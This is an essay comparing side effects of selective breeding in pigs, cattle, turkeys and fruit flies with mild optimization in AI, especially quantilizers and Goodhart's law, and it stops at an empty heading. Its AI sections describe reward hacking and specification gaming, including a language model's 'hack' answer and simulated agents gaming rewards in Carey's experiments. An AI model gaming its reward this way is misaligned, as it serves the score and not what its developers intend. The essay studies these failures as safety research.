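# Does mild optimization avoid hidden costs? Evidence from side effects of artificial selection

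## Selective breeding, its side effects and the case for mild optimization

Selective breeding, also called artificial selection, means choosing which animals or plants become parents so that later generations show more of a wanted trait. Farmers have practised it since they domesticated livestock some 12,000 years ago, and over the past century they have used pedigrees, records and statistics to do it. The gains are large, but other traits change too, and fertility, health or ease of birth often get worse. Some AI safety researchers expect a similar pattern from machines that pursue a stated goal very hard. One remedy they propose is mild optimization, or deliberately stopping short of the highest achievable score on that goal. Breeders have in effect tried both hard and mild selection on many species over many generations, and have often recorded what else changed.

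In 1992 Danish pig breeders began selecting for the total number of piglets born per litter, and the improved animals took about four years to reach ordinary farms in numbers. *The Ethical and Welfare Implications of Large Litter Size* (Rutherford, Baxter and colleagues, 2011) reports that the average Danish litter grew from 12.1 piglets to 16.1 between 1996 and 2009. The share that died before weaning, counting stillbirths, rose from 18.2% to 24.2%, and stillborn piglets per litter rose from 0.9 to 1.9. Farmers weaned 2.3 more piglets per litter and lost 1.7 more. In the United Kingdom, litters stayed close to 12 over the same years, and mortality went from 18.6% to 18.1%. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but it counts against a cause common to all European pig farming, such as feed or disease.

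The biology is consistent with this. Piglets in large litters are crowded in the womb and born lighter, and births take longer. Most Western sows have 12 to 14 teats, and the average Danish litter grew larger than a sow could feed.

In 2004 the breeders switched to selecting for the number of piglets alive five days after birth. *Selection for increased number of piglets at day five after farrowing* (Nielsen, Su and colleagues, 2013) found that by 2010 litters in the breeding herds had grown further while mortality had fallen. Results were worse on ordinary farms, where 9.7 million of 41.9 million piglets, about 23%, died in 2020, according to Aarhus University's *New breeding goals to reduce pig mortality*. It quotes a professor at the university who blames the continuing growth in litter size.

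### How breeders measure selection

Truncation selection is the simplest way to select. The breeder scores every animal on the target trait, sets a cut-off and keeps every animal above it as a parent, whatever its other qualities. The Danish programme ranked animals with a statistical model instead of the raw count. The proportion selected, p, is the share of scored animals that the breeder keeps. A lower p means stronger selection.

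On its own, p does not reveal how much better than average the parents are, because that also depends on how much the animals vary. Breeders therefore use the selection intensity, i. As Groen Kennisnet's *9.5 Selected proportion and selection intensity*, a chapter of a Dutch online textbook, defines it, i is the distance between the selected parents' mean and the population mean, in standard deviations. (The standard deviation, σ, measures spread: in a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of animals lie within one σ of the mean.)

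If a trait is normally distributed, i depends only on p. Lecture notes from the University of New England in Australia give the formula i = z/p, where z is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off. Keeping the top 10% puts the cut-off 1.282 standard deviations above the mean, where the curve's height is 0.1755, so i = 0.1755/0.10 = 1.755. The values below, rounded to two decimals, come from Groen Kennisnet's *9.5.1 Appendix*.

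| Proportion selected (p) | Selection intensity (i) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 20% | 1.40 |
| 10% | 1.76 |
| 5% | 2.06 |
| 1% | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 |

As selection gets stricter, the same proportional cut in the number of animals kept yields a smaller gain. A breeder who goes from keeping half the animals to keeping one in twenty gains about 1.26 standard deviations. Going from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, also a tenfold cut, adds only 0.70.

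Good parents do not pass on all of their advantage. A sow may have had a large litter because of good feed, or luck. Heritability, h², is the share of a trait's variance that parents pass on additively to offspring, and for litter size Nielsen and colleagues estimated it at only 0.10 in Danish Landrace pigs and 0.12 in Yorkshires. Putting the pieces together gives the response, R, the change in the population mean that one generation of selection produces:

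R = i × h² × σ

Groen Kennisnet's *9.6 Selection response* derives this short formula from a more general one that also covers selection on relatives' records. The short formula holds when breeders judge each animal by its own performance.

Frankham, Jones and Barker (1968), in *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, selected fruit flies for the number of bristles on one segment of the abdomen, a trait that is easy to count but has no farm value. Their females started with a mean of 21.7 bristles and a standard deviation of 2.02, and earlier work on the strain suggested a heritability of 0.15. If the experimenter keeps the top 10% of each sex, the selected mothers average 1.755 × 2.02 = 3.5 bristles more than the population, or about 25.2. Their daughters keep 15% of that difference, so R is 0.53 and the next generation of females averages 22.2. With p at 80%, R drops to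 0.11, so five generations of this milder selection raise the mean about as much as one generation of the stronger selection.

Over twelve generations, the equation predicted the average response well. The flies responded as if heritability were 0.164, excluding the 80% lines, where the response was too small to measure reliably. The equation predicted individual lines much less well, and replicates under identical treatment often drifted far apart. Conclusions about side effects are therefore less secure when they rest on only one or two selected lines.

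The terms in the older literature can also be confusing. "Selection intensity" sometimes means the proportion kept, so a smaller number means stronger selection. Frankham and colleagues list "selection intensities" of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 100%, where 100% is no selection at all. When they write that higher intensities gave more response, the highest intensity is 10%. Jones (1969), in *Effects of Artificial Selection on Rates of Inbreeding*, describes lines under "20% selection intensity", meaning that one fly in five became a parent. Here "intensity" always means i, and a percentage always means p.

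### Correlated responses and hidden costs

A correlated response is a change in one trait caused by selection on another. It arises largely because many genes affect more than one trait. The genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the inherited parts of two traits vary together. Nielsen and colleagues estimated the genetic correlation between litter size and piglet mortality at 0.28 in Landrace pigs and 0.22 in Yorkshires. These correlations are modest, but their effects add up because selection acts in the same direction every generation.

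Some correlated responses are welcome and many do not matter. A hidden cost is harm to something that the selection criterion does not measure, even if people can see the harm. Danish farmers could see that piglets were dying, but the ranking of breeding stock did not account for these deaths until 2004.

In *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare*, van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) attribute breeders' neglect of important traits to money and convenience. Growth and yield are profitable and easy to record, and growth is fairly heritable. Fertility has low heritability, and many health and welfare traits are difficult or expensive to record. Delay in noticing the damage makes the problem worse. According to Groen Kennisnet, people usually notice it only afterwards, because it builds up slowly and they get used to it.

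Selective breeding can go a long way before anyone objects to its side effects. AgResearch Magazine's *Spotting Top-Notch Toms* reported that by 1998 male turkeys could weigh 85 pounds, against about 20 for a hen starting to lay, and that heavy, broad-breasted lines had low fertility. Essentially all of the nearly 300 million turkeys raised each year in the United States came from artificial insemination. In Belgian White-and-Blue cattle, selection for large calves made caesarean section almost the standard way to give birth. Texel sheep also had difficult births, but breeders selected against the problem, and the share of ewes needing help fell.

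Some hidden costs arise without a genetic correlation. When only a few animals become parents, their descendants soon have to mate with relatives, which causes inbreeding depression, a loss of health or fertility. Van Marle-Köster and Visser describe how artificial insemination let dairy breeders use a few outstanding bulls very widely, which spread inherited defects along with high milk yield. Those particular bulls carried the defects, which need not be related to milk yield.

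### Why some AI researchers want weaker optimization

The worry about AI starts from the same gap between what people measure and what they want. A developer expresses a goal as a score, and the score leaves things out. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market but doesn't include avoiding a crash. A weak search finds ordinary trades, and among these a higher score mostly means a better result. A more powerful search also finds stranger options, and the ones with the highest scores may be ones the developer doesn't want. Researchers call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, a term from economics for measures that stop tracking their purpose once somebody optimizes them.

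Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can never specify their intentions exactly, and that training never fully satisfies even the specified goal. Past some point, they argue, further optimization is therefore liable to make the outcome worse by the developer's own standards. Because nobody can locate that point beforehand, they call for a principled limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. They consider severe failure the plausible default under strong optimization, based on mathematical results about when proxies fail, but moving from the claim that such failure can happen to the claim that it will is a judgement.

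A better-defined proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor devised at MIRI. It ranks a trusted set of options by the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction instead of taking the best one. Its expected harm is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the expected harm from picking at random from the whole set. A breeder who keeps the top 10% of a flock does something very similar.

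Taylor's limit applies to each choice, so its counterpart in breeding is a cap on how strongly breeders select in each generation. Maier and colleagues worry instead about optimization that continues without end, and the counterpart there is a cap on how far the population may move from its founders over the whole programme. A breeder can stay within the per-generation cap for a century and still produce a population very far from its founders.

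### Less harm, or the same harm later?

The case for mild optimization depends on harm per unit of gain, meaning how much fertility or health the population loses for each extra piglet, kilogram or bristle. Gentler selection normally does less harm per generation because everything changes more slowly, but the gain is smaller too, so less harm per generation is weak evidence for mild optimization.

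In Denmark, mortality rose by 6 percentage points while litters grew by 4 piglets, or 1.5 points per extra piglet. If breeders had selected at half the speed and mortality had still risen by 1.5 points per extra piglet, farms in 2009 would have had litters of about 14 and mortality of about 21%. They would still have reached 16 piglets and 24% about thirteen years later. Slower selection would have given people more time to notice the problem and change course, but it would have reduced mortality at the same litter size only if gentler selection added less mortality per extra piglet.

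The Danish figures don't show which of these is right. The ratio fell from about 2 points per extra piglet up to 2003 to about 1 point afterwards, when breeders changed their criterion and farms could also have changed how they managed large litters.

British beef cattle show why a yearly rate of harm means little unless it is divided by the gain. *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement* (William G. Hill, 2008) cites trends for breeds whose bulls sire calves for slaughter. Their genetic merit for beef, expressed in money, rose by about £0.43 a year in 1991–95 and £0.69 a year in 1999–2003. The share of calvings that needed no help fell by about 0.34 percentage points a year in both periods, so the harm per £1 of gain fell from roughly 0.8 points to 0.5 as progress sped up. These figures are not enough to conclude that faster selection is safer, because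 much else may have changed between the two periods.

Three features of a breeding programme might predict the harm: the strength of selection in each generation, the total distance the population has moved from its founders, and the number of parents. These tend to go together. If a breeder scores 200 animals, keeping half leaves 100 parents, while keeping the top 10% leaves 20. The population with 20 parents moves further in the same number of generations and becomes inbred faster. If its fertility then collapses, any of the three could be responsible. Sometimes, though, weak selection is combined with few parents. Hill notes that selection in laboratory experiments is typically much less intense than commercial breeders can achieve, but the populations are smaller, so a mildly selected laboratory line may suffer more inbreeding than a strongly selected commercial one.

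A good design can separate the effect of selection strength from that of the number of parents. Frankham and colleagues bred some of their fly lines from 10 pairs every generation but chose those 10 from 100, 50, 25 or about 12 pairs, so strength varied while the number of parents stayed fixed. To separate strength from how far the trait has moved, one has to compare lines after the same response, not after the same number of generations.

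The right remedy depends on what causes the harm. If stronger selection does more harm even when the trait moves equally far and the number of parents is the same, the breeding evidence supports mild optimization. If harm depends on how far the trait has moved, limiting selection in each generation only delays it. Avoiding it requires a limit on total change, which means giving up any further gain. If the problem is too few parents, the breeder can keep selecting the top 10% but score more animals. Scoring 1,000 animals instead of 200 gives 100 parents instead of 20.

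## What a quantilizer guarantees, and how a breeder resembles one

In Taylor's design, the trusted options form the base distribution, and each has a known probability. MIRI gives the example of the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. The quantilizer goes down the ranked list from the top until the probabilities add up to a fraction q, and discards the rest. It picks one of the remaining options at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q at 10%, the choice comes from the best tenth of what a person might do. With q at 100%, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the option with the highest score.

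A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a maximizer goes wrong. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways. It gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a "hack" 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but an imperfect reward scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the hack triggers a part of the reward that has nothing to do with quality. A maximizer therefore gives the hack every time. A quantilizer with the same three answers would do as follows:

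| q | Chance of the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% or less | 100% | 0.40 |

Moderate selection helps here because it removes the mediocre answer. Under stricter selection, the hack makes up a growing share of what remains, and at 5% the result is already worse than imitation. A designer who watched only the reward would not notice, because the average reward keeps rising down the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this setting as a risky knob because turning it seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

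### The bound and why it holds

Write D(a) for the probability of option a in the base distribution and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Options below the cut-off have Q(a) = 0. The options above it had a combined probability of q, and the quantilizer scales them up so that they add to 1, which makes Q(a) = D(a)/q. If an option straddles the cut-off, it gets only the probability left over, which is no more than that. So for every option:

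Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that option a does, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected harm. With q = 10%, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and with q = 1%, at most 100 times. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is or whether anyone has thought of it, which makes the result attractive for hidden costs.

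Taylor also proved that no other rule does better on the stated goal while offering the same protection. To keep expected harm within 1/q times the base level for every conceivable kind of harm, a rule must not give any option a probability above D(a)/q, because a harm that only this option causes would then break the limit. Under that cap, a quantilizer achieves the highest expected score by giving the top option as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, and so on until the total reaches 1. A maximizer has no such cap, so it may choose an option that the base distribution would produce once in a million draws, and expected harm could then be a million times the base level.

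Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, derived the same rule from Goodhart's law. Taylor treated the score as an estimate of true value and assumed only that it doesn't overestimate by much on average across the base distribution. Within that limit, an imagined adversary places the errors where they do the most damage. The best response is to quantilize with some value of q, or to do nothing if no quantilizer can guarantee a positive result.

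### When imitation or maximizing is better

The proof requires harm to be non-negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens without that assumption. Carey splits the designer's true goal into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden reward, which the designer left out. Demonstrations of the task serve as the base distribution, and Carey assumes that they lose at most k of hidden reward on average. The demonstrations must therefore reflect whatever the designer forgot to write down.

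Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if hidden reward can only subtract from the total. The quantilizer's expected performance is then at least its expected explicit reward minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the explicit reward and the possible loss. The best q therefore depends on how quickly the explicit reward improves toward the top of the list, and imitation is better if it hardly improves.

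The answer changes if hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not. A maximizer can then lose no more than that limit, so it should take the highest explicit reward unless the limit is so large that imitation is safer. One of these two strategies, maximizing or imitating, always has a guarantee at least as good as the quantilizer's.

If hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has any guarantee. Suppose two options are equally likely in the demonstrations, with hidden rewards of −1,000 and +1,000. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the harmful option has the higher explicit score, a quantilizer with q = 50% picks it every time and loses the benefit that offset the harm. That harm could be arbitrarily large. MIRI notes the same weakness in its summary of Taylor's paper: quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have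 very high or very low value.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the explicit reward differed from the real aim. A car in a valley had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for how far to the right it was. A hopping robot had to move forward without falling but was rewarded for how far it leaned. In a pinball game, the reward was the score, while the real aim was to score without trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play, ranging in number from 380 for pinball to 3,835 for the hopping robot.

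Systems trained to maximize the explicit reward gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers outperformed them. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with q = 1% did clearly better at hopping, but larger values of q brought little improvement, and quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The experiments were small, with five training runs for each quantilizer, and the systems only approximated true quantilizers. The results are stronger evidence against maximizing a bad reward than for choosing quantilization over imitation.

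### Is a quantilizer only a weak maximizer?

*Quantilization*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In November 2021 a contributor to the forum raised the more damaging objection that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer that can use only log₂(1/q) bits to specify its strategy. A bit is one yes-or-no choice. Taking the top half of the options uses one bit, the top 10% about 3.3, and the top millionth about 20.

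A quantilizer and a maximizer limited to about n bits of output perform equally well, give or take a fixed number of bits. Suppose strategies are computer programs drawn at random. An n-bit program turns up roughly once in every 2ⁿ draws, so a quantilizer with q a little below 1/2ⁿ must do at least as well as the best n-bit program. Conversely, in a long numbered list of random draws, an entry from the top 1/2ⁿ will almost certainly appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ, and a maximizer can specify it by its position, which takes about n bits. MIRI's researchers had already considered making AI safe by restricting its output and had not been satisfied, so the critic concluded that quantilizers fail too.

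Another forum user replied that a quantilizer's performance depends entirely on the base distribution. If a robot's base distribution is random motor commands, nearly every draw leaves it twitching on the floor, and q must be extremely small for the robot to achieve anything. Suppose the base distribution instead comes from people who operate the robot by remote control and manage to make coffee about half the time. A quantilizer that draws from the top 25% of their attempts will do better than they do, with only two bits of selection.

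The reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it leaves the base distribution with nearly all the work.

*Embedded Agency* describes a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is almost certainly safe, while a search for the most extreme apple may find the rotten one. Random picking is reassuring only if somebody knows that most of the apples are sound, and it is hard to see where a distribution of actions known to be mostly safe would come from for tasks that nobody has done before.

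*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports limits on optimization without relying on quantilizers. It models an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed, imperfect reward based on outcomes. Under its conditions, specifying a safe reward would take an impractical amount of information about what the designer wants, and a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a coding agent for an electricity grid that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted, so it would be very unlikely to damage the grid. The paper also proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results, but finding that amount is as hard as choosing q.

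### Truncation selection as quantilizing

For a breeder who uses truncation selection, the base distribution is the animals alive and scored in the current generation. The breeder ranks them by the target trait and selects the top proportion p, which corresponds to q. A quantilizer takes only one option from the top fraction, while a breeder takes them all, but a parent drawn at random from the selected group follows exactly the same distribution as a quantilizer's choice.

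Taylor's bound therefore applies directly. Suppose 10 animals in a flock of 1,000 have a defect, and the breeder keeps the top 20% as parents. Even if the defect raises the target trait and all 10 are selected, the defect can reach at most 5% of the 200 parents. If the defect is unrelated to the target trait, its expected share among parents stays at 1%. If the breeder kept only the best animal, the defect could reach 100% of parents.

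The calculation assumes that all parents leave equal numbers of offspring, which is often untrue in farming. Suppose a breeder keeps one of 100 males and 50 of 100 females. The one male supplies half of the next generation's genes, so the limit on a defect's frequency is the average of 100 times the starting frequency on the male side and 2 times on the female side, or 51 times. Calculating the limit from the overall proportion selected, 25.5%, gives only about 4 times. When a breeder relies on a few outstanding sires, the overall proportion therefore badly understates how much a defect can spread.

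The bound is also much more useful for rare problems than for common ones. If a fifth of the animals have a problem, the bound at p = 20% allows every parent to have it. Danish piglet mortality was already 18% in 1996, so for a breeder keeping the top 10% of sows, the bound would have allowed any mortality rate. Ordinary fertility is also a difficulty because it varies in both directions around the average, like the hidden reward in Carey's last case. At p = 50%, a breeder could keep only the less fertile half of the herd and stay within every limit Taylor proved.

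### How the guarantee weakens over generations

In the next generation the breeder selects from the offspring of the selected animals, and the base distribution has changed. The simplest case is a single allele, meaning one version of a gene. If the allele has frequency x₀ among the founders, its frequency among the selected parents is at most x₀/p. Inheritance doesn't change its expected frequency, so the same limit holds for the offspring. Then the breeder selects again and the limit grows by another factor of 1/p. After t generations:

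xₜ ≤ x₀/pᵗ

For an allele that starts at 0.1%, the limit at p = 20% is 0.5% after one generation, then 2.5%, 12.5% and 62.5%. By the fifth generation, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer restricts the allele's frequency. At p = 50%, this takes ten generations.

Gentler selection keeps this limit lower for the same gain. Nine generations at p = 50% give a total selection intensity of 7.2, slightly more than the 7.0 from five generations at p = 20%. The limit for the allele is 51% under the gentler selection, compared with over 100% under the stronger. This advantage of mild selection is small, because an allele reaches the limit only if almost every animal that carries it is selected in every generation. If the allele has only a modest effect on the target trait, far fewer of its carriers are selected.

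The logarithm from the bits objection also appears here. The geneticist Motoo Kimura held that when a type takes over a population, selection has created log₂(1/starting frequency) bits of genetic information. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) disputes this measure, on the grounds that a question with only two possible answers can never yield more than one bit. A breeder can use the same number to work out the minimum number of generations needed. An allele that starts at a frequency of one in 64 needs six bits of selection to take over, and therefore at least six generations at p = 50%, if chance plays no part.

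The guarantee weakens much faster for harms that depend on combinations of genes. The simplest example is a recessive defect, which appears only in animals with two copies of an allele. If the allele's frequency is 10% and mating is random, 1% of animals have the defect and another 18% carry one copy without showing it. Suppose the allele raises the target trait and the breeder keeps the top 20%. The selected group may then include every affected animal and every carrier, which raises the allele's frequency to 50% among the parents. In that case 5% of the parents have the defect, which is within the bound, but 25% of their offspring do.

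The share has risen 25-fold, or (1/p)², because each affected animal needs two parents and selection acted on both. The same reasoning applies to any combination of genes if the population is large and the selected parents mate at random. Any genetic type is at most 1/p times as common among the selected parents as it was before, so any pairing is at most 1/p² times as common. Selection among the offspring adds another factor of 1/p, which raises the limit to 1/p³ for each parent of the second generation and 1/p⁶ for a pair. After one more round, the limit is 1/p⁷ for each parent and 1/p¹⁴ for a pair.

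Each exponent is the number of ancestors on which selection acted. An animal in the third generation has 2 parents, 4 grandparents and 8 great-grandparents, so the exponent is 14. After t generations it is 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 2. The table shows how many times more common an allele or a combination could become than in the same population bred at random.

| Generation | One allele, p = 50% | Combination, p = 50% | One allele, p = 20% | Combination, p = 20% |
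|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 25 | 15,625 |
| 3 | 8 | 16,384 | 125 | 6.1 billion |

A harmful combination that would occur in one animal in a million could thus reach 1.6% in three generations, even if the breeder keeps half the animals every time. These are worst cases, and a real population would fall far short of them, because reaching them would require selection to favour the combination through every ancestor. Still, the proof that limits the expected harm from a quantilizer's single choice rules out very little after a few generations of breeding. For combinations, the limit at equal gain is even lower under strong selection, because five generations involve only 62 ancestors and nine involve 1,022. But both limits are too high to be useful, so the comparison means little.

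The columns differ because of sexual reproduction. An animal that reproduced by cloning would have one parent, one grandparent and so on, and the slower-growing limit of 1/pᵗ would apply to its whole set of genes. Population geneticists have found a similar difference between asexual and sexual populations. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), the number of selective deaths needed to fix an allele doesn't depend on how strong selection is, and Kimura identified this number with the information gained. The relation holds very generally in asexual populations but fails with recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring.

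In a model by the physicist David MacKay, a population gains up to about one bit per generation if mutation is its only source of variation, while recombination allows a gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a much lower limit, typically a few bits per generation for all the genetic information that an organism expresses. The ancestor count above does not depend on which limit is right.

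### Limits per generation and limits in total

Under a per-generation limit, such as a cap on p, each generation becomes the base distribution for the next. The founders came from a population that was already surviving and reproducing. Their selected great-grandchildren may include many animals of a kind that random breeding would almost never have produced, so we don't have the same grounds for trusting them. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem for machines, where a quantilizing agent has no special reason to make its successors quantilize. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

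A total limit keeps the founders as the base distribution. In its strictest form, the breeder quantilizes over the founders and copies the animals chosen. The guarantee never weakens, however long the programme runs. At q = 20%, a defect in 1% of founders can reach at most 5% of the copies. But the result can never exceed the best founder. The founding females of Frankham and colleagues' fruit flies averaged 21.7 bristles, and the best of 1,000 would have had about 28. At 0.53 bristles per generation, the rate worked out earlier for p = 10%, the average female would pass that number in the thirteenth generation. B. H. Yoo selected fly lines for dozens of generations, and they far exceeded any founder.

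A breeder could set a looser total limit by comparing the selected population with one bred at random for the same number of generations. Suppose the breeder wants no allele to become more than 10 times as common over ten generations. Keeping about 79% of the animals in each generation satisfies this limit, and the ten generations produce roughly the gain of two generations at p = 10%. To apply the same limit to every combination of genes, the breeder could reject only about one animal in 900 in each generation.

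## Why gentler selection should not lower the harm per unit of gain

The limits above describe the worst that selection could do to a herd. Breeders forecast its probable effect on an unselected trait using the genetic correlation between that trait and the selected trait.

### Where genetic correlations come from

The main source of side effects is pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. Doebley and colleagues studied two regions of the genome that help to distinguish maize from its wild relative teosinte, and measured nine traits. According to the lecture slides *Two steps forward -- one step back*, one region affected all nine traits and the other affected eight. A farmer who favoured either region to improve one trait would have changed most of the others.

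A correlation can also come from different genes that lie close together on a chromosome. Parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches, so when selection favours an allele that raises the target trait, nearby alleles can spread with it. This is called hitchhiking. The geneticist Philip Hedrick examined long-term experiments that selected mice for weight gain. Alleles of two coat-colour genes had changed in frequency by more than chance could explain, and Hedrick attributed this mainly to hitchhiking.

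Hitchhiking fades with time because recombination keeps reshuffling chromosomes and eventually separates even genes that sit close together, but it cannot separate two effects of the same gene.

### The correlated response formula

Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, give the standard formula, which they take from a textbook by the geneticist Douglas Falconer. If trait 1 is the target and trait 2 is some other trait, one generation of selection changes the mean of trait 2 by:

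CR = i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂

CR is the correlated response, r is the genetic correlation, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. Heritability is h², so h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities.

The formula calculates how much trait 2 changes when breeders select on the target. The selected parents are i standard deviations above average on the target, but only part of this advantage is genetic. The genetic part of their target trait is i × h₁ of its own standard deviations above average. Multiplying by r gives the corresponding shift in the genetic part of trait 2, also in standard deviations. Multiplying by the size of that standard deviation, h₂ × σ₂, converts the shift into the units of trait 2, such as piglets or days.

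The response in the target is R = i × h₁² × σ₁, as before. Dividing one by the other gives the change in trait 2 per unit of gain:

CR / R = r × (h₂ × σ₂) / (h₁ × σ₁)

The selection intensity i cancels when harm is divided by gain. A breeder who keeps more animals for breeding reduces both in the same proportion, so the harm per unit of gain stays the same.

Suppose the target has a heritability of 0.3 and fertility has a heritability of 0.1, with a genetic correlation of −0.3 between them. Correlations of this size do occur: ICBF's *Genetic correlation* (2015) gives −0.3 for milk yield and the percentage of fat in the milk. Each standard deviation of gain then costs 0.3 × √(0.1/0.3) = 0.17 standard deviations of fertility. If the breeder wants to raise the target by three standard deviations, the results are as follows, with every change in standard deviations of the trait concerned:

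| Proportion selected (p) | Gain per generation | Fertility lost per generation | Generations needed | Total fertility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.527 | 0.091 | 5.7 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 0.420 | 0.073 | 7.1 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.239 | 0.041 | 12.5 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.105 | 0.018 | 28.6 | 0.52 |

After six generations, the herd whose breeder kept half the animals would have lost only 0.25 standard deviations of fertility, but gained only 1.4 standard deviations in the target trait. The fertility loss would be less than half that of the herd whose breeder kept a tenth.

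### When intensity could matter

The formula treats each trait as the sum of many genes with small effects. It holds the genetic correlation constant, assumes that fertility falls in a straight line as the target rises, and leaves out chance and natural selection. None of these simplifications is exactly right, especially over twelve generations. But an error in the formula favours gentler selection only if the harm depends on the speed of the change.

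If each further step away from the founders does more damage than the last, the third standard deviation of gain does more harm than the first for both breeders, so a curved relationship makes no difference to the comparison. Slow selection may even do more harm by chance, since with the same number of parents, more generations bring more inbreeding and more random drift in allele frequencies. Genes of large effect could make the intensity of selection matter, because, as Bohren and colleagues note, the usual formula for how selection changes an allele's frequency does not hold for them.

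Changing correlations are the most obvious worry. Selection makes some alleles common and others rare, and the correlation changes with them. In lecture notes titled *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, Walsh (2016) warns that the genetic variances measured at the start usually predict a few generations well but have essentially no predictive power over the long term. Still, if the genes have small effects, the correlation should change along much the same path at either speed. In one generation, the frequency x of an allele that raises the target changes by about:

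i × (a/σ₁) × x × (1 − x)

Here a is the amount that one copy of the allele adds to the target. An allele that adds a tenth of a standard deviation and starts at a frequency of 20% reaches about 40% after 5.7 generations at p = 10%, or after 12.5 generations at p = 50%. If the other genes behave the same way, the two herds have nearly the same genetic make-up at the same gain, and therefore nearly the same correlation.

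Parker (1966), in *Genetic Correlation and Response to Selection in Simulated Populations*, varied the intensity of selection in a computer simulation by keeping 20%, 50% or 80% of the offspring. Each population had 48 parents per generation and ran for 30 generations. Each trait depended on 48 genes, and the two traits shared 12, 24 or 36 of them, which gave starting correlations of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

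When Parker kept half the offspring or more, the correlation stayed close to its starting value in most runs. When Parker kept 20%, it fell, and it fell sharply after the fifteenth generation if heritability was high. But by then these populations had undergone as much total selection as they would have in 26 generations at 50%. Parker compared populations at the same generation, so the correlation could have fallen because the 20% populations had changed more.

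The harm per unit of gain can also stay steady while the genetics change substantially. This ratio equals the genetic covariance of the two traits, a measure of how much they vary together, divided by the genetic variance of the target. In one of Parker's populations at p = 50%, the covariance fell from 18 to about 9 over 30 generations. The variances fell by roughly the same proportion, so the correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.70. Overall, the correlated responses agreed closely with theory.

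Gentler selection has an advantage with hitchhiking, because it gives recombination more time to separate harmful alleles from useful ones. Suppose a harmful allele lies near a useful one and recombination separates them in 10% of cases per generation. Ignoring the effect of selection itself, 55% of the original association remains after the faster programme's 5.7 generations and 27% after the slower programme's 12.5. The advantage is small for very close neighbours. If recombination separates them in only 1% of cases, 94% remains after the faster programme and 88% after the slower one. Genes on different chromosomes lose nearly all their association within six generations, so slower selection hardly helps there either. Some neighbouring alleles are beneficial, and slower selection loses some of their benefit.

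Natural selection could matter more. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* extends the breeder's equation to two traits that are both under selection:

R₁ = V₁β₁ + V₁₂β₂

R₂ = V₂β₂ + V₁₂β₁

V₁ and V₂ are the genetic variances, V₁₂ is the genetic covariance, and β₁ and β₂ measure how strongly selection acts on each trait directly. If selection doesn't act on fertility directly, β₂ is zero, and R₂/R₁ reduces to V₁₂/V₁ however strong the selection on the target is. But less fertile animals leave fewer young even if the breeder chooses them, so β₂ is usually above zero. Natural selection then pushes fertility back up in every generation, and a slower programme has more generations in which this can happen.

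If β₂ is 0.1 in the worked example, on a scale where keeping the top 10% makes β₁ about 1.76, the fertility lost for the same three standard deviations of gain is 0.47 at p = 10%, 0.40 at p = 50% and 0.25 at p = 80%. Gentler selection does reduce the harm per unit of gain here, but most of the reduction comes from the very mild selection at 80%, which needs 30 generations. Going from 10% to 50% lowers the loss by only 0.06. The benefit also depends on leaving natural selection to work. When turkey farmers use artificial insemination, birds that could not have mated still have offspring, which weakens natural selection on the ability to mate.

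According to *Predicting long-term response to selection*, natural selection is likely to oppose the breeder even in experiments with truncation selection, acting either on the target trait or on traits correlated with it.

### Why side effects are hard to predict

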